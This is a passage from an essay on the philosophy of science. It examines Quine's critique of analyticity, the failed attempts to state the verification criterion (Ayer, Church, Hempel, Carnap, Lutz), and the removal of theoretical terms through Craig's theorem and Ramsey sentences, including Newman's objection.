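The five steps assume that people can sort claims into observations, theorems and whatever remains. Quine attacked this assumption in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). On Frege's account, "No bachelor is married" is analytic because "bachelor" means "unmarried man". Quine asked what makes the two expressions mean the same. A dictionary only reports that people already use them alike. Being able to swap them without making a true sentence false is not enough, because "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may also pass this test if all creatures with one have the other, though they differ in meaning. Adding the word "necessarily" separates the pairs, since bachelors are necessarily unmarried but creatures with hearts do not necessarily have kidneys. But Quine saw no way to explain "necessarily" here except as "analytically", the notion he wanted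 explained.

Carnap specified the analytic statements of an artificial language by rules. Quine replied with the same complaint as in the first step, that he understood which statements the rules picked out but not what it meant to call them analytic.

H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson answered in 1956 that people agree about new cases, so they must be drawing some distinction. If a man says his three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, his friends will not believe him. If he says the child is an adult, they will not know what he means. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks there is no difference at all, but it does not remove the doubt about mathematics.

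Quine also attacked the belief that each statement has its own set of experiences that would confirm or refute it. In the same essay, reprinted in *From a logical point of view*, he wrote that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science". The failed searches of August 1801 illustrate this. The astronomers expected a planet in a certain place and did not see one. They could doubt the computed orbit, Piazzi's measurements or his honesty, or they could conclude that there was no planet. Each of these views found supporters. Logically, they could also have rejected Newton's theory. Their observations did not determine which belief to drop, so they had to judge which change would do least damage to the rest of their beliefs.

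For Quine, therefore, beliefs about lasting bodies are more deeply embedded than beliefs about Ceres, but not different in kind. He compared physical objects to Homer's gods. People introduce both to make sense of experience, and physical objects do this better. Quine also had a test for a theory's ontological commitments, the things that must exist if the theory is true. In 1948 he summed it up in the slogan that to be is to be the value of a variable. Gauss's result amounts to "there is an *x* such that *x* moves round the sun on this ellipse". This is true only if such a thing exists, so anyone who accepts it accepts that the planet exists. The same test commits physicists to numbers, since they say that there is a number that gives the planet's distance.

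Quine wrote that his view blurs "the supposed boundary between speculative metaphysics and natural science". This is a problem for positivists, who needed the boundary to keep metaphysics out. But it also weakens the charge that they rely on a special metaphysical assumption without admitting it. If most of science consists of claims that are neither pure observations nor pure theorems, then the belief in lasting bodies is no more suspect for that reason than most of science.

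### Conventions

The positivists' oldest answer to this argument is that people adopt the general assumptions rather than discover them. Carnap would say that the astronomers had chosen the framework of things, which has rules for treating separate sightings as being of one thing and for putting events in one order of time. "Is this the star Piazzi saw?" is then an internal question, one asked within the framework, and von Zach answered it in the ordinary way.

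This fits the assumption that things continue to exist when nobody perceives them, since no observation could decide that. But people who talked only of specks of light, and used Gauss's calculation just as a recipe for predicting them, would have trouble explaining why they had tried this recipe. Gauss tried it because he thought there was a body for the sun to attract. Carnap would count this as another reason to keep the language of things.

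On this reply, all that remains of metaphysics is a choice of language, and Carnap's definition of metaphysics shows that he had never attacked that choice. In a remark he added to a 1959 translation of one of his essays, he defined metaphysics as alleged knowledge of the essence of things that goes beyond "empirically founded, inductive science". He explicitly exempted attempts to generalise the results of the sciences.

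In *What Was Carnap Rejecting When He Rejected Metaphysics?*, Creath gives two examples of Carnap's target. Mortimer Adler, a colleague of Carnap's at the University of Chicago, told a seminar that he could prove from purely metaphysical principles that humans did not descend from other animals. Carnap did not mind the challenge to biology, but he was startled that Adler thought fossils had no bearing on the matter. The other example is the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who thought that a special intuition could correct the distortions of science. In Paris on 6 April 1922, he argued for twenty minutes that Einstein was wrong about time. Einstein replied in one minute that there was no such thing as a philosopher's time.

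Gauss assumed one planet and one time, but he did not use either assumption to overrule an observation. Physicists gave up the assumption of a single time when Einstein found a better theory. So even if the argument from interpretation succeeds, it does not vindicate Adler or Bergson.

### Principles that change

Reichenbach had accepted much of the argument in 1920, before he became a leading positivist. In *The Theory of Relativity and A Priori Knowledge* he agreed that equations describe nothing until physicists coordinate the symbols with things in the world, and that physicists need principles to do this. One of his examples was a principle that says which states at successive times belong to the same thing, which is what Gauss needed. Reichenbach thought Kant had conflated two claims about such principles, that they are certain for all time and that they help make something an object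 of knowledge. In Reichenbach's view, relativity had refuted only the first. Schlick soon persuaded him to call the principles conventions instead.

Friedman revived the idea in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001). Newton's law of gravitation describes how strongly bodies accelerate towards one another, but "accelerate" has no definite meaning until we specify what the motion is relative to. Newton's laws of motion do this by defining the frames of reference in which a body moves steadily in a straight line if no force acts on it. An astronomer therefore cannot test the law of gravitation by observing Ceres without assuming the laws of motion. Friedman called such principles relatively a priori. They come before experience within one theory, but a scientific revolution can replace them, as general relativity replaced Newton's.

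A follower of Quine will say that the laws of motion differ from other beliefs only in being harder to give up. Friedman replied that if an astronomer drops a well-entrenched fact about Jupiter, the law of gravitation may turn out false, but if he drops the laws of motion without replacing them, the law of gravitation no longer makes a definite claim. This is a real difference, though it may depend on how physicists set out the theory, since they can often derive the same results from different starting points.

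Friedman's view keeps more of Kant than Carnap's reply does, because Friedman also thought that philosophical debate helps scientists move rationally from one set of principles to the next. Schlick would have disliked the term "a priori", but he could hardly have called the principles nonsense, since physicists state them clearly, use them in every calculation and change them when their theories stop working.

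### Hypotheses that succeed

Norton would treat the assumptions about Ceres as hypotheses. Astronomers supposed that there was one body and that Piazzi was honest, and finding the planet gave them excellent evidence for both. In *Against Metaphysics*, Norton answers people who call empiricism a kind of metaphysics by saying that the label reveals no flaw in an argument that rests on experience. He also objects to philosophers who call the foundations of physics "experimental metaphysics", which he thinks is as unwise as putting astronomy and astrology in one department. Most of these philosophers would reply that they still ask the old questions but have changed their methods.

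Norton's approach works very well for the particular assumptions and less well for the general ones. To count the sighting of 31 December as a success, an astronomer must already assume that the speck is an object, that the clock measures the same time as Piazzi's and that the notes from 7 December record what happened that day. Norton accepts that scientific results support each other in this way, but none of these results is evidence against a Ceres that vanishes whenever it is unobserved. He can object that this story is arbitrary, and almost everyone will agree. But an astronomer who prefers a Ceres that continues to exist is relying on experience of other things that he already assumed to last.

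The astronomer thus keeps at least one belief that goes beyond all possible observation. By the positivists' strictest standard it is metaphysics, but it commits the astronomer to very little. Norton thinks experience can never decide, for example, *how* things last. Some philosophers hold that the whole of a thing exists at each moment, and others that only a part of it does, as only one frame of a film is on the screen at a time. Gauss needed Ceres to last from February to December, but he didn't need an opinion on whether it lasted whole or in parts. Metaphysicians who argue about this are doing what the positivists objected to, and they cannot defend themselves by pointing out that astronomers need planets to last.

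## Can the verification rule be stated, and does it pass its own test?

A positivist who accepts that the planet Ceres exists, but dismisses the dispute over whether it persists as a whole or in temporal parts, needs a rule that separates the two. Roughly, the rule is that a factual statement must make some difference to what people could observe. Philosophers have been trying to make this rule exact since the 1930s.

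### Ayer's test and its repair

Strict versions of the rule do not work. If observations must be able to prove a statement, laws of nature fail, as the Circle had found. If observations must be able to refute it, "There is at least one red swan" fails, because finding swans of other colours cannot refute it. Some statements fail both versions. Nobody can prove that every liquid has a boiling point without testing every liquid, and nobody can refute it, because a liquid that has not boiled yet might boil at a higher temperature.

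In 1936 Ayer therefore required only that observations be relevant to a statement. He called a record of an actual or possible observation an experiential proposition. On his test, a statement is factual if we can deduce an experiential proposition from it and certain other premises, but not from those premises alone. "Arsenic is poisonous" passes because, if we add the premise that a rat has eaten arsenic, we can deduce that the rat will fall ill. We could not deduce this from the added premise alone.

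Isaiah Berlin soon noticed that Ayer had put no limit on the other premises. *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004), a set of course notes from the University of Notre Dame, uses "The Absolute is lazy" as an example. Together with the premise "If the Absolute is lazy, then this is red", it implies "This is red". The added premise does not imply this alone, so "The Absolute is lazy" passes Ayer's test. The same method works for any sentence S and any observation statement O, with "If S then O" as the added premise.

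Ayer restricted the premises in his 1946 second edition. He called a statement directly verifiable if it is an observation statement, or if together with other observation statements it implies an observation statement that they do not imply alone. He called a statement indirectly verifiable if, together with other premises, it implies a directly verifiable statement that those premises do not imply alone. Each of the other premises must be analytic, directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable.

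This blocks Berlin's objection. "If the Absolute is lazy, then this is red" entails an observation statement only if we add that the Absolute is lazy, which is not an observation statement. So the conditional is not directly verifiable, and Ayer need not allow it as a premise.

### Church's refutation

The American logician Alonzo Church found a way round the repair when he reviewed the book in 1949. He needed only three observation statements, O<sub>1</sub>, O<sub>2</sub> and O<sub>3</sub>, none of which implies another. For any sentence S, he built the compound

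(not-O<sub>1</sub> and O<sub>2</sub>) or (O<sub>3</sub> and not-S)

Suppose that O<sub>1</sub> is "The lamp is on", O<sub>2</sub> is "The door is open", O<sub>3</sub> is "It is raining" and S is "The Absolute is lazy". The compound is then "Either the lamp is off and the door is open, or it is raining and the Absolute is not lazy." The argument runs as follows:

1. Add O<sub>1</sub> to the compound. If the lamp is on, the first half is false, so the second half must be true and it is raining. The lamp's being on does not imply rain by itself, so the compound is directly verifiable, and Ayer has to allow it as a premise.
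2. Add S to the compound instead. If the Absolute is lazy, the second half is false, so the first half must be true and the door is open.
3. If the compound does not imply by itself that the door is open, then S has made the difference, and S is indirectly verifiable.
4. If the compound does imply by itself that the door is open, then each half must imply it, including "It is raining and the Absolute is not lazy". Rain alone does not imply an open door, so not-S has made the difference, and not-S is directly verifiable.

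So either S or its denial passes, whatever S is. This is enough to ruin the test, because nobody wants a rule on which a sentence can be nonsense while its denial is meaningful. "The Absolute is lazy" passes without step 4, because "It is raining" and "The Absolute is not lazy" do not together imply "The door is open."

Nobody would ever have a reason to assert Church's compound, but Ayer required only that the other premises be verifiable, not already verified. Carnap did require in 1935 that they be verified, and Lutz (2014), in *Carnap on empirical significance*, shows that the result is even worse. Suppose somebody has seen that it is raining and that the door is open. "It is raining, and if the Absolute is lazy, the door is open" implies that it is raining, so by Carnap's definition she has verified it. Together with "The Absolute is lazy", this sentence implies that the door is open,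 which she has also seen, so by the same definition she has verified that the Absolute is lazy.

Carl Hempel, a German philosopher close to the Circle, had identified a common source of such trouble in 1945. Two plausible principles together imply that evidence for one claim supports every claim. The first is that evidence for a claim supports any theory that implies the claim, as finding Ceres near the predicted place supported Newton's theory. The second is that evidence for a theory supports whatever follows from the theory. By the first principle, rain supports "It is raining and the Absolute is lazy", because that sentence implies that it is raining. The sentence also implies that the Absolute is lazy, so by the second principle rain supports that too.

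### Hempel gives up the sharp line

Hempel did not want to discredit the project. Its guiding idea was that two sentences differ in meaning only if they differ in what they imply about experience. *Empiricist Criteria of Cognitive Significance*, which combines surveys he published in 1950 and 1951, compares this idea to the pragmatists' maxim that a difference must make a difference to be a difference.

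In his surveys of the proposed criteria, Hempel found that each shut out part of science or let in nonsense. By 1951 he had concluded that people should not ask whether a single sentence is significant, because sentences have consequences for experience only as parts of a theory. Quine made a similar argument that year. Hempel also thought that significance "is a matter of degree". He proposed that philosophers stop sorting theories into significant and non-significant ones, and instead compare how precise, simple and systematic they are and how well the evidence supports them.

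Hempel's standards describe quite well how scientists choose between theories, but they don't let positivists dismiss metaphysics as meaningless. If somebody adds "The Absolute is lazy" to the theory of gases, the new theory is slightly less simple than the old one and makes the same predictions. By these standards it is worse, but still meaningful.

### Later criteria

Carnap still wanted a sharp line between meaningful and meaningless language, and in 1956 he tried to draw it for individual words. He assumed that scientists have stated their theory, along with rules that connect some of its words with observation. A theoretical term is then significant if some sentence containing it, added to the theory and rules, lets people predict an observation that they could not predict without that sentence. A metaphysician can no longer invent a premise that links the Absolute to an open door, because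 he has to use the rules that scientists have already adopted.

Few terms in physics connect directly with observation, so Carnap also let a term pass with the help of terms that had already passed. This was reasonable, but Lutz shows that it makes the test far too weak. His example, put into words, is a theory in which every red thing is "blessed" and anything blessed but not red is "chosen". "Blessed" passes because if a stone is not blessed, it follows that it is not red. "Chosen" then passes with the help of "blessed", because a stone that is blessed but not chosen must be red. But if only red things happen to be blessed, the theory lets people call anything chosen, whatever they observe.

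David Kaplan raised a different objection in 1975. He took a good theory and replaced one of its quantities throughout with a pair of new ones that always occur together. The predictions stay the same, but neither new term yields a prediction by itself, so both fail Carnap's test. Richard Creath replied in 1976 by letting terms pass in groups. Uebel credits James Justus with reviving Carnap's approach in 2014. Justus saw no reason why such split quantities should pass, since physicists distrust them. Lutz is less hopeful, because Creath's version is weaker than one that was already too weak, and the example of the chosen stones supports him.

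Even a repaired version would have a drawback, because a term would be significant only relative to a theory. Perrin conceded that the laws of chemistry do not determine the absolute weight of atoms. In a chemistry that contained only those laws, the phrase "the weight of a single atom" would not have been significant, although chemists understood the phrase and physicists later measured the weight.

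David Lewis went back to whole sentences in *Statements Partly about Observation* (1988). He pointed out that if only statements entirely about observation are meaningful, theoretical science is meaningless along with metaphysics. A more tolerant empiricist has to accept statements that are partly about observation. This is easy to make exact, for instance by requiring that something about observation follow from the statement. But then "It is raining and the Absolute is lazy" qualifies, and a metaphysician can get any doctrine accepted by attaching it to a weather report. The empiricist can object that only the first half is about observation, but to exclude the second half she has to say which parts of a statement count separately. That is just as hard to do in physics, where people often need several hypotheses to deduce one observation.

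In 1984 Brian Skyrms proposed that a sentence is significant if some observation would change its probability. Rain makes "It is raining and the Absolute is lazy" more probable, but only because of the first half. It doesn't change the probability that the Absolute is lazy, so the criterion improves on earlier ones by separating the two halves. But it requires someone to say how probable it is that the Absolute is lazy, and anyone who can do so already treats that claim as something that could be true. "The Absolute is lazy" also passes for anyone who believes that a lazy Absolute brings rain. Elliott Sober has suggested testing theories against their rivals instead. In *On Sober's Criterion of Contrastive Testability*, Lutz (2010) replies that almost any theory passes this test, because Sober is too permissive about extra assumptions, as Ayer was.

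Lutz nevertheless thinks the search succeeded. In *Criteria of Empirical Significance* (2013), he argues that criteria by Ayer, Karl Popper, Lewis and others fit together into a coherent whole. In the later paper on Carnap, he finds a working criterion in Carnap's 1958 method for dividing a theory into two parts. One part, the theory's Ramsey sentence, replaces each theoretical term with "something" and keeps everything the theory implies about observation. The other part is the statement that if the Ramsey sentence is true, the theory is true. Carnap counted this statement as analytic because it only settles how people use the theoretical terms. Assuming it, Lutz proves that the same theories can be established by observation, refuted by observation and translated into observational terms, namely those whose Ramsey sentences are not truths of logic. This also allows for Hempel's degrees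 of significance, because one theory's Ramsey sentence may imply more than another's.

When the method is applied to "The Absolute is lazy", replacing both terms leaves "Something is somehow", which is a truth of logic. Carnap counted the rest, "If something is somehow, the Absolute is lazy", as analytic. So the sentence comes out true by stipulation, and an opponent who prefers "The Absolute is not lazy" can make that true by stipulation too. As Lutz says, metaphysics becomes analytic. Both sentences are meaningful, but they make no claim about the world.

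He also admits that the observation language has to include general statements about all objects, not just observable ones, and that the method does not cover evidence that only makes a theory more probable. A positivist who accepts these limits has an exact criterion. But the Circle wanted to show that metaphysicians say nothing at all, and by this criterion metaphysicians are only defining their terms.

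### The rule applied to itself

Even an exact version of the verification principle would have to pass its own test. The principle does not seem to be analytic, because people can deny it without contradicting themselves, and no one has described an observation that would count against it. It therefore seems to be meaningless by its own standard.

Uebel shows that Ayer was misleading when he later wrote that the Vienna Circle tended to ignore this difficulty. Its members had met the problem in the 1920s, when they studied Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, at the end of which Wittgenstein calls his own propositions nonsensical. Neurath objected that these propositions were metaphysics. Schlick described philosophy as the activity of clarifying meanings, and the verification principle as a mere truism. Calling it a truism did not help much, since a truism is still a statement. In 1934 Carnap had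 an imaginary critic raise the objection: "You positivists and antimetaphysicians yourselves cut off the branch on which you sit."

Carnap answered that philosophers should make clear whether they mean a thesis as an assertion or as a proposal. If he asserts that physicists today use only testable sentences, anyone can check this by reading what physicists write. If he constructs a language and asserts that all its synthetic sentences are testable, this follows from the language's rules, so it is analytic. If he proposes that scientists adopt such a language, he asserts nothing true or false, and others can only ask whether adopting it is a good idea. From 1936 he treated the verification rule as a proposal, and its mildest version was "Every synthetic sentence must be confirmable."

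In 1946 Ayer called the rule a definition, though one "not supposed to be entirely arbitrary", because he thought it matched how people ordinarily understand scientific hypotheses and common-sense statements. But it is wrong as a report of what people mean by "meaning", since plenty of people think they understand "God exists" without having any test in mind. If the rule instead proposes a new use of the word, it gives a theologian no reason to abandon the old one. Ayer himself later asked why anyone should adopt it.

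The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar point in 1965. To rule out metaphysics and theology, he wrote, the rule had to depart from the customary notion of meaning, so it was disingenuous to present it as a clarification of that notion. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) he turned to Carnap's proposal. The positivists had argued for it, he said, and their arguments "had to be" non-starters. He also thought Carnap's reasoning was circular. Carnap offered proposals because his principle of tolerance left people free to choose a language. But according to Putnam, Carnap could be tolerant only because he thought it made no sense to ask which language fits the way things really are. He thought this because nobody could test the answer, and that reason assumes the verification rule.

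This would be a serious objection if Carnap had claimed to prove that no language fits reality better than another, but Thomas Ricketts replied in 1994 that Carnap claimed no such thing. Putnam assumed that people understand "the way things really are" apart from any particular language, and Carnap would have asked him to explain the phrase. Putnam was not persuaded, and complained that a Carnap who holds no doctrines and only asks for clarification was "just not the Carnap I knew and loved".

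Uebel adds that an argument for a proposal needs to show only that the proposal serves some purpose. Carnap compared choosing a language to choosing an engine for an aeroplane, and engineers can test engines. Similarly, people can use the history of science to judge whether scientists do better when they insist on confirmable statements. Einstein's definition of simultaneity is evidence that they do, while Mach's rejection of atoms shows the danger of applying such a demand too strictly. Claims about what has helped or hindered scientists pass the verification rule, so Carnap can defend his proposal without breaking the rule.

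But a proposal does not entitle Carnap to tell Bradley that he is talking nonsense. A journal may decide to print only papers with testable claims, but that does not make papers published elsewhere gibberish. In 1928 Carnap put "This rock is sad" on a list of meaningless expressions that ended with "bu ba bi". By 1937 he counted "This stone is now thinking about Vienna" as meaningful but false, because he now preferred a different language and not because he had learned anything new about stones. If a sentence can go from meaningless to false for that reason, then "meaningless" means only that the sentence is excluded from the language Carnap recommends.

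Carnap could still ask a metaphysician what difference it would make if his claim were false. The British philosopher Antony Flew put this question to religious believers in 1950. He imagined a believer who says that God loves us as a father loves his children, and who qualifies the claim further whenever someone mentions undeserved suffering. Flew thought the believer may end up asserting nothing, and he called this "the death by a thousand qualifications".

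Flew's question doesn't need an exact criterion. The believer has to answer from premises he actually accepts, so Church's compound doesn't help him. But if he has no answer, that may only mean his belief is untestable. Flew would have to show that such a believer has no belief at all, and a proposal about the language of science can't establish that. Unless he can show it, the positivist can only object, much as Hume did, that nobody could know whether the belief is true.

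### Understanding before checking

In the article that refuted Ayer's first test, Berlin also discussed an objection to the claim that a statement's meaning is the way people verify it. He wrote that he would have to know what a statement meant before he "could think of possible ways of verifying" it. Margaret MacDonald had raised the same objection after Schlick lectured in London in 1932. She was puzzled about how, on Schlick's view, she could know which experiences would verify which propositions.

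Berlin himself thought the objection "not as formidable as it looks". A supporter of the theory can say that understanding a sentence is being able to conceive of the circumstances in which it would be true. On this view, the nurse does not first understand "The man in the next bed is in pain" and then look for a way to check it. When she learned the word "pain", she learned, among other things, what would show that somebody is in pain. Schlick agreed that nobody can start verifying a statement before knowing what it means. He identified a statement's meaning with the possibility of verifying it, not with actually verifying it.

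In 2018 Francis Jeffry Pelletier and Bernard Linsky revived the objection and argued that this reply begs the question. Someone who does not know what a sentence means cannot know which experiences would confirm it, and so cannot use those experiences to learn its meaning. Uebel answers that they describe how a person discovers the meaning of an unfamiliar sentence, whereas Schlick was describing what a competent speaker already knows. This seems right, because an account of what meaning consists in does not need to explain how people discover the meanings of particular sentences.

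A better objection is that people understand a new sentence because they know its words and how the words combine, and they often work out afterwards how to check it. If the method of checking were the meaning, a statement of an oxygen molecule's weight would have meant something different in each of the experiments Perrin compared, and he could not have been impressed that the results agreed. Schlick could reply that the meaning includes every possible way of checking the sentence. But then physicists who had thought of only one method would not have fully known what they were measuring, and anyone who found another would still have to recognise it as a way of checking the same claim.

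None of this counts against the criterion Carnap held from 1935, after he had separated truth from verification. On his view, people can understand a sentence before they look for a way to test it, as Berlin wanted. But if they find that no test is possible, Carnap's rule excludes the sentence as lacking cognitive meaning, even though they understand it. He can hardly tell them that there is nothing to understand, so he has to say that he is only leaving the sentence out of the language of science.

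## Can a theory be reduced to observations plus mathematics?

Under Carnap's proposal, physicists may talk about electrons as long as somebody can test what they say. But positivists also hold that knowledge consists of observations and their logical and mathematical organisation, and an electron is neither an observation nor a piece of mathematics. If this is literally right, physicists should be able to restate their theories without mentioning electrons.

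Some theoretical terms are easy to reduce to observations. In *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, Hempel (1958) pointed out that "Wood floats on water and iron sinks" is a poor law, because some heavy woods sink and a hollow iron ball can float. Physicists do better with specific gravity, which is a body's weight divided by its volume. A solid body floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. Nobody sees specific gravity, but the term is only an abbreviation and can always be replaced with "weight divided by volume".

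### Words that resist definition

Carnap showed with his burnt match that this method fails for "soluble", and it also fails in psychology. Hempel took an example from Edward Tolman, who tried to define what it is for a rat to expect food at a certain place. Roughly, the rat expects food there if this conditional is true: if it is hungry, has learned one path and now finds it blocked, then it runs down the path that points straight to that place. A rat that has never seen the maze satisfies this definition for every place, for the same reason that the match counted as soluble.

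The obvious repair is to define "soluble" by what a thing *would* do in water. Hempel thought that nobody had explained clearly enough what this "would" means. A positivist has a further reason to avoid this definition, since nobody can observe what the burnt match would have done in water.

Carnap called his own partial definition of "soluble", which covers only things that somebody has put in water, a reduction sentence. In symbols it is

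W → (S ↔ D)

where W stands for "someone puts it in water", S for "it is soluble" and D for "it dissolves", and the arrows mean "if … then" and "if and only if". Carnap pointed out that chemists can settle the case of the match by adding a law, for example that two pieces of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood have failed to dissolve, so the match was insoluble. The question stays open only for substances that nobody has ever put in water. Chemists could close it by decree and call all untested things insoluble, but they would have to withdraw the decree whenever one of those things dissolved.

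Carnap's other example was electric current. Physicists can measure a current by the heat it produces in a wire, by how far it turns a magnetic needle, or by how much silver it separates out of a solution. If they introduce the word "current" with a reduction sentence for each method, the sentences together imply that whenever the needle turns by a certain amount, a certain amount of silver will separate in a minute. This claim about needles and silver could be false. So introducing the word this way both gives it a meaning and makes a factual claim, which is awkward for positivists who want to keep the two separate.

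Carnap admitted that a word introduced by reduction sentences cannot in general be eliminated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013), by accepting such words he rejected an essential tenet of early positivism, that every meaningful statement can be translated into the language of observation.

### The theoretician's dilemma

A positivist may not need to translate the word "current" if she can do without it. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner argued this way about hidden states. Suppose an experimenter withholds food from a rat, the rat becomes hungry, and its hunger makes it press a lever. If each step determines the next, the experimenter can predict the pressing from the missed meals without mentioning hunger. Hempel turned this into a dilemma about all theories. Scientists do not need theoretical terms that fail to connect observations,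 and they do not need terms that succeed either, because they can then connect the observations directly.

In 1953 the American logician William Craig proved a theorem that seems to support the dilemma. Suppose a theory is formal enough for a machine to recognise its axioms and check its proofs, and its words divide into observational and theoretical ones. Craig showed how to construct another theory that contains only the observational words and has exactly the same observational consequences.

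The construction puts all the proofs in the old theory in a fixed order and picks out those whose conclusions contain only observational words. If proof number 5,000 ends with "Iron rusts in damp air", the new theory has an axiom that repeats this sentence 5,000 times, joined by "and". The repetition is a trick that adds nothing to the content, but it lets a reader check whether the axiom belongs in the new theory by counting the copies and looking up proof 5,000.

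Hempel did not recommend this to scientists. The list of axioms is infinite, even when a few would have been enough. Every observational consequence of the old theory becomes an axiom in some form, and Craig himself wrote that such axioms "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". They are hardly the organisation of observations that positivists said knowledge was. Nobody can write the list without the old theory either, because the axioms come from its proofs.

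Hempel also argued that Craig's substitute loses some predictions. He imagined a small theory whose theoretical terms are "white phosphorus" and "ignition temperature". It states that white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and burns the skin. It also states that white phosphorus has an ignition temperature of 30°C, and that anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame when the air around it is warmer than that. These seven statements logically imply nothing about observable things, because something else might have all five of the first properties. Craig's method therefore produces a theory with no factual content. But a chemist who finds a lump with all five properties will conclude that it is probably white phosphorus and expect it to catch fire in air warmer than 30°C.

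A positivist could add a law that lumps with these five marks usually catch fire. But she would first have to watch some of them burn, whereas the chemist already has a reason to be careful with the lump in front of him. Hempel concluded that the dilemma falsely assumes that theories exist only to let people deduce some observations from others. Scientists also use them to make probable predictions, simplify what they know and find new lines of research.

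### "There is some property"

The English mathematician Frank Ramsey proposed a neater way to remove theoretical terms. In *Theories* (1929) he divided a theory into a primary system, which describes what people observe, and a secondary system of theoretical statements, with a dictionary to connect them. He then replaced the theoretical terms with phrases like "there is some property".

Take a theory of magnets with two axioms. Every bar that someone has stroked with a lodestone, a naturally magnetic rock, is magnetised. Every magnetised bar picks up iron filings. "Magnetised" is the only theoretical term, and Ramsey's method gives:

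*There is some property such that every bar that someone has stroked with a lodestone has it, and every bar that has it picks up iron filings.*

This is the theory's Ramsey sentence, which Carnap used in his 1958 method. Like Craig's list, it keeps all the theory's observational consequences, but it is a single sentence. Ramsey compared a theory to a story that begins "Once upon a time". If a physicist later finds that red heat destroys magnetism, she has to add "and red heat destroys it" to the same sentence, because a new sentence beginning "There is some property" might be about a different property.

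The Ramsey sentence also avoids a circularity that Joseph Sneed described in 1971. Physicists must rely on some law of mechanics to measure a force, but they need measurements of force to test the laws. With the Ramsey sentence, they claim only that some quantity fits all the laws and the observed motions together, so they need not measure force first.

Hempel thought the Ramsey sentence was perhaps the most satisfactory way to understand a theory. But he denied that it gets rid of hidden things, since anyone who asserts it still asserts that the hidden property exists.

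### Newman's objection

How much people assert with "there is some property" depends on what they count as a property. Logicians usually count any set of things as one, so "being one of these two bars" is as good a property as any other. Suppose there are only four bars.

| Bar | Has someone stroked it with a lodestone? | Does it pick up filings? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes |
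| C | No | Yes |
| D | No | No |

Four bars form 2⁴ = 16 sets, including the empty one. For the Ramsey sentence to be true, one of these sets must include A and B, which somebody has stroked, and leave out D, which does not pick up filings. Two sets qualify, {A, B} and {A, B, C}. If B stopped picking up filings, no set would qualify, because it would have to include B and also leave it out. The Ramsey sentence is therefore true exactly when every stroked bar picks up filings, even if someone is moving the filings with threads.

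The Cambridge mathematician Max Newman had raised this difficulty against Bertrand Russell, who held that we know nothing about unperceived things except their structure. *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) explains structure with a map of a group of people, which has a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other. If there are four people and each knows exactly two of the others, the map is a ring. But any four things can form a ring under some relation. For a spoon, a shoe, the moon and the Eiffel Tower, we can list the pairs spoon and shoe, shoe and moon, moon and tower, tower and spoon. "Being a pair on this list" is a relation, and its map is a ring. So claiming only that *some* relation arranges these things in a ring amounts to claiming only that there are four of them. By the same reasoning, Russell's view implies that we know only how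 many things the unperceived world contains. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

In *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (2017), Lutz argues that Newman refuted only one reading of Russell. He thinks we may know how particular relations are arranged without knowing which objects they connect, and that this knowledge is far from trivial. Newman had already allowed that a map is informative if we know which relation its lines stand for. But it is hard to see how we could know which relation they stand for when the things it connects are unperceived. Russell thought the relation was causal continuity, but Newman replied that if we knew anything directly about the nature of causal continuity, we would know more than structure.

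A Ramsey sentence has more content than Russell's claim because it keeps its observational words. Zahar (2004) defends it on this ground in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*. Jeffrey Ketland complains in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) that philosophers often misreport the objection as showing that only a number is left. He gives the correct result in a sequel to that post. A Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory could be right about everything observable and there are enough unobservable things for it. For example, if the theory of magnets added that each magnetised bar contains a thousand invisible particles, its Ramsey sentence would be true only if there were enough things to serve as the particles.

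Even this is slightly more than the truth of all the observational consequences. Another of Ketland's posts, *Does the Truth of a Ramsey Sentence Reduce to its Observational Consequences?* (2013), takes a counterexample from Johan van Benthem about the counting numbers, which also works for an endless row of lamps. Suppose that the first lamp has a hidden property, that whenever a lamp has it the next one does too, and that some lamp lacks it. No set of lamps fits this description, because every lamp is a finite number of steps from the first, so the property would pass to all of them. The Ramsey sentence is therefore false. But ordinary logic cannot express that every lamp is a finite number of steps away, so nothing false about the row itself follows from the theory.

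Such cases are rare outside mathematics. So for most purposes, a Ramsey sentence adds to the observations only a claim about how many things there are. This makes its content very close to what van Fraassen thinks a scientist must believe when she accepts a theory. It is also a problem for structural realists, who think science reveals the structure of the unobservable world, if not its nature, and hoped Ramsey sentences would express that structure.

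### Natural properties

Most people will feel that "being A or B" is not a real property. Newman foresaw that somebody might insist on "real" relations, and David Lewis proposed something similar in 1984 in reply to a related argument by Putnam. On this view, some sets are natural because their members are alike, as electrons are, while others are arbitrary collections. If "there is some property" means "there is some natural property", the Ramsey sentence might be false even though every stroked bar picks up filings, because the bars might have nothing relevant in common.

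Lewis had another use for the restriction. In 1970 he had defined theoretical terms outright, so that "magnetised" names the one property that fits the theory, or nothing if none or several fit. If any set counts as a property, both {A, B} and {A, B, C} fit, so "magnetised" names nothing. Gerhard Schurz suggested in 2005 that Lewis's definitions become plausible again if only natural kinds count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Panu Raatikainen argued in 2021 that without some such restriction, arguments like Putnam's remain a severe problem for Lewis.

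Positivists cannot easily use this reply. Mathematics treats all sixteen sets of bars alike, and nobody can see that one set is natural and another is not. By the positivists' own definition, a claim that neither mathematics nor observation can settle is metaphysics. A small-e empiricist like Norton has less trouble, because he can say that successful predictions are evidence that the magnetised bars really are alike. But that conclusion goes beyond his observations, so he has given up trying to reduce the theory to them.

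Restricting Ramsey sentences to natural properties may not even save structural realism. Dewar (2017) argues in *Ramsey equivalence* that if Ramsey sentences captured the structure that theories describe, any two theories with equivalent Ramsey sentences would describe the same structure. He finds this implausible even with the restriction.

### Carnap accepts the result

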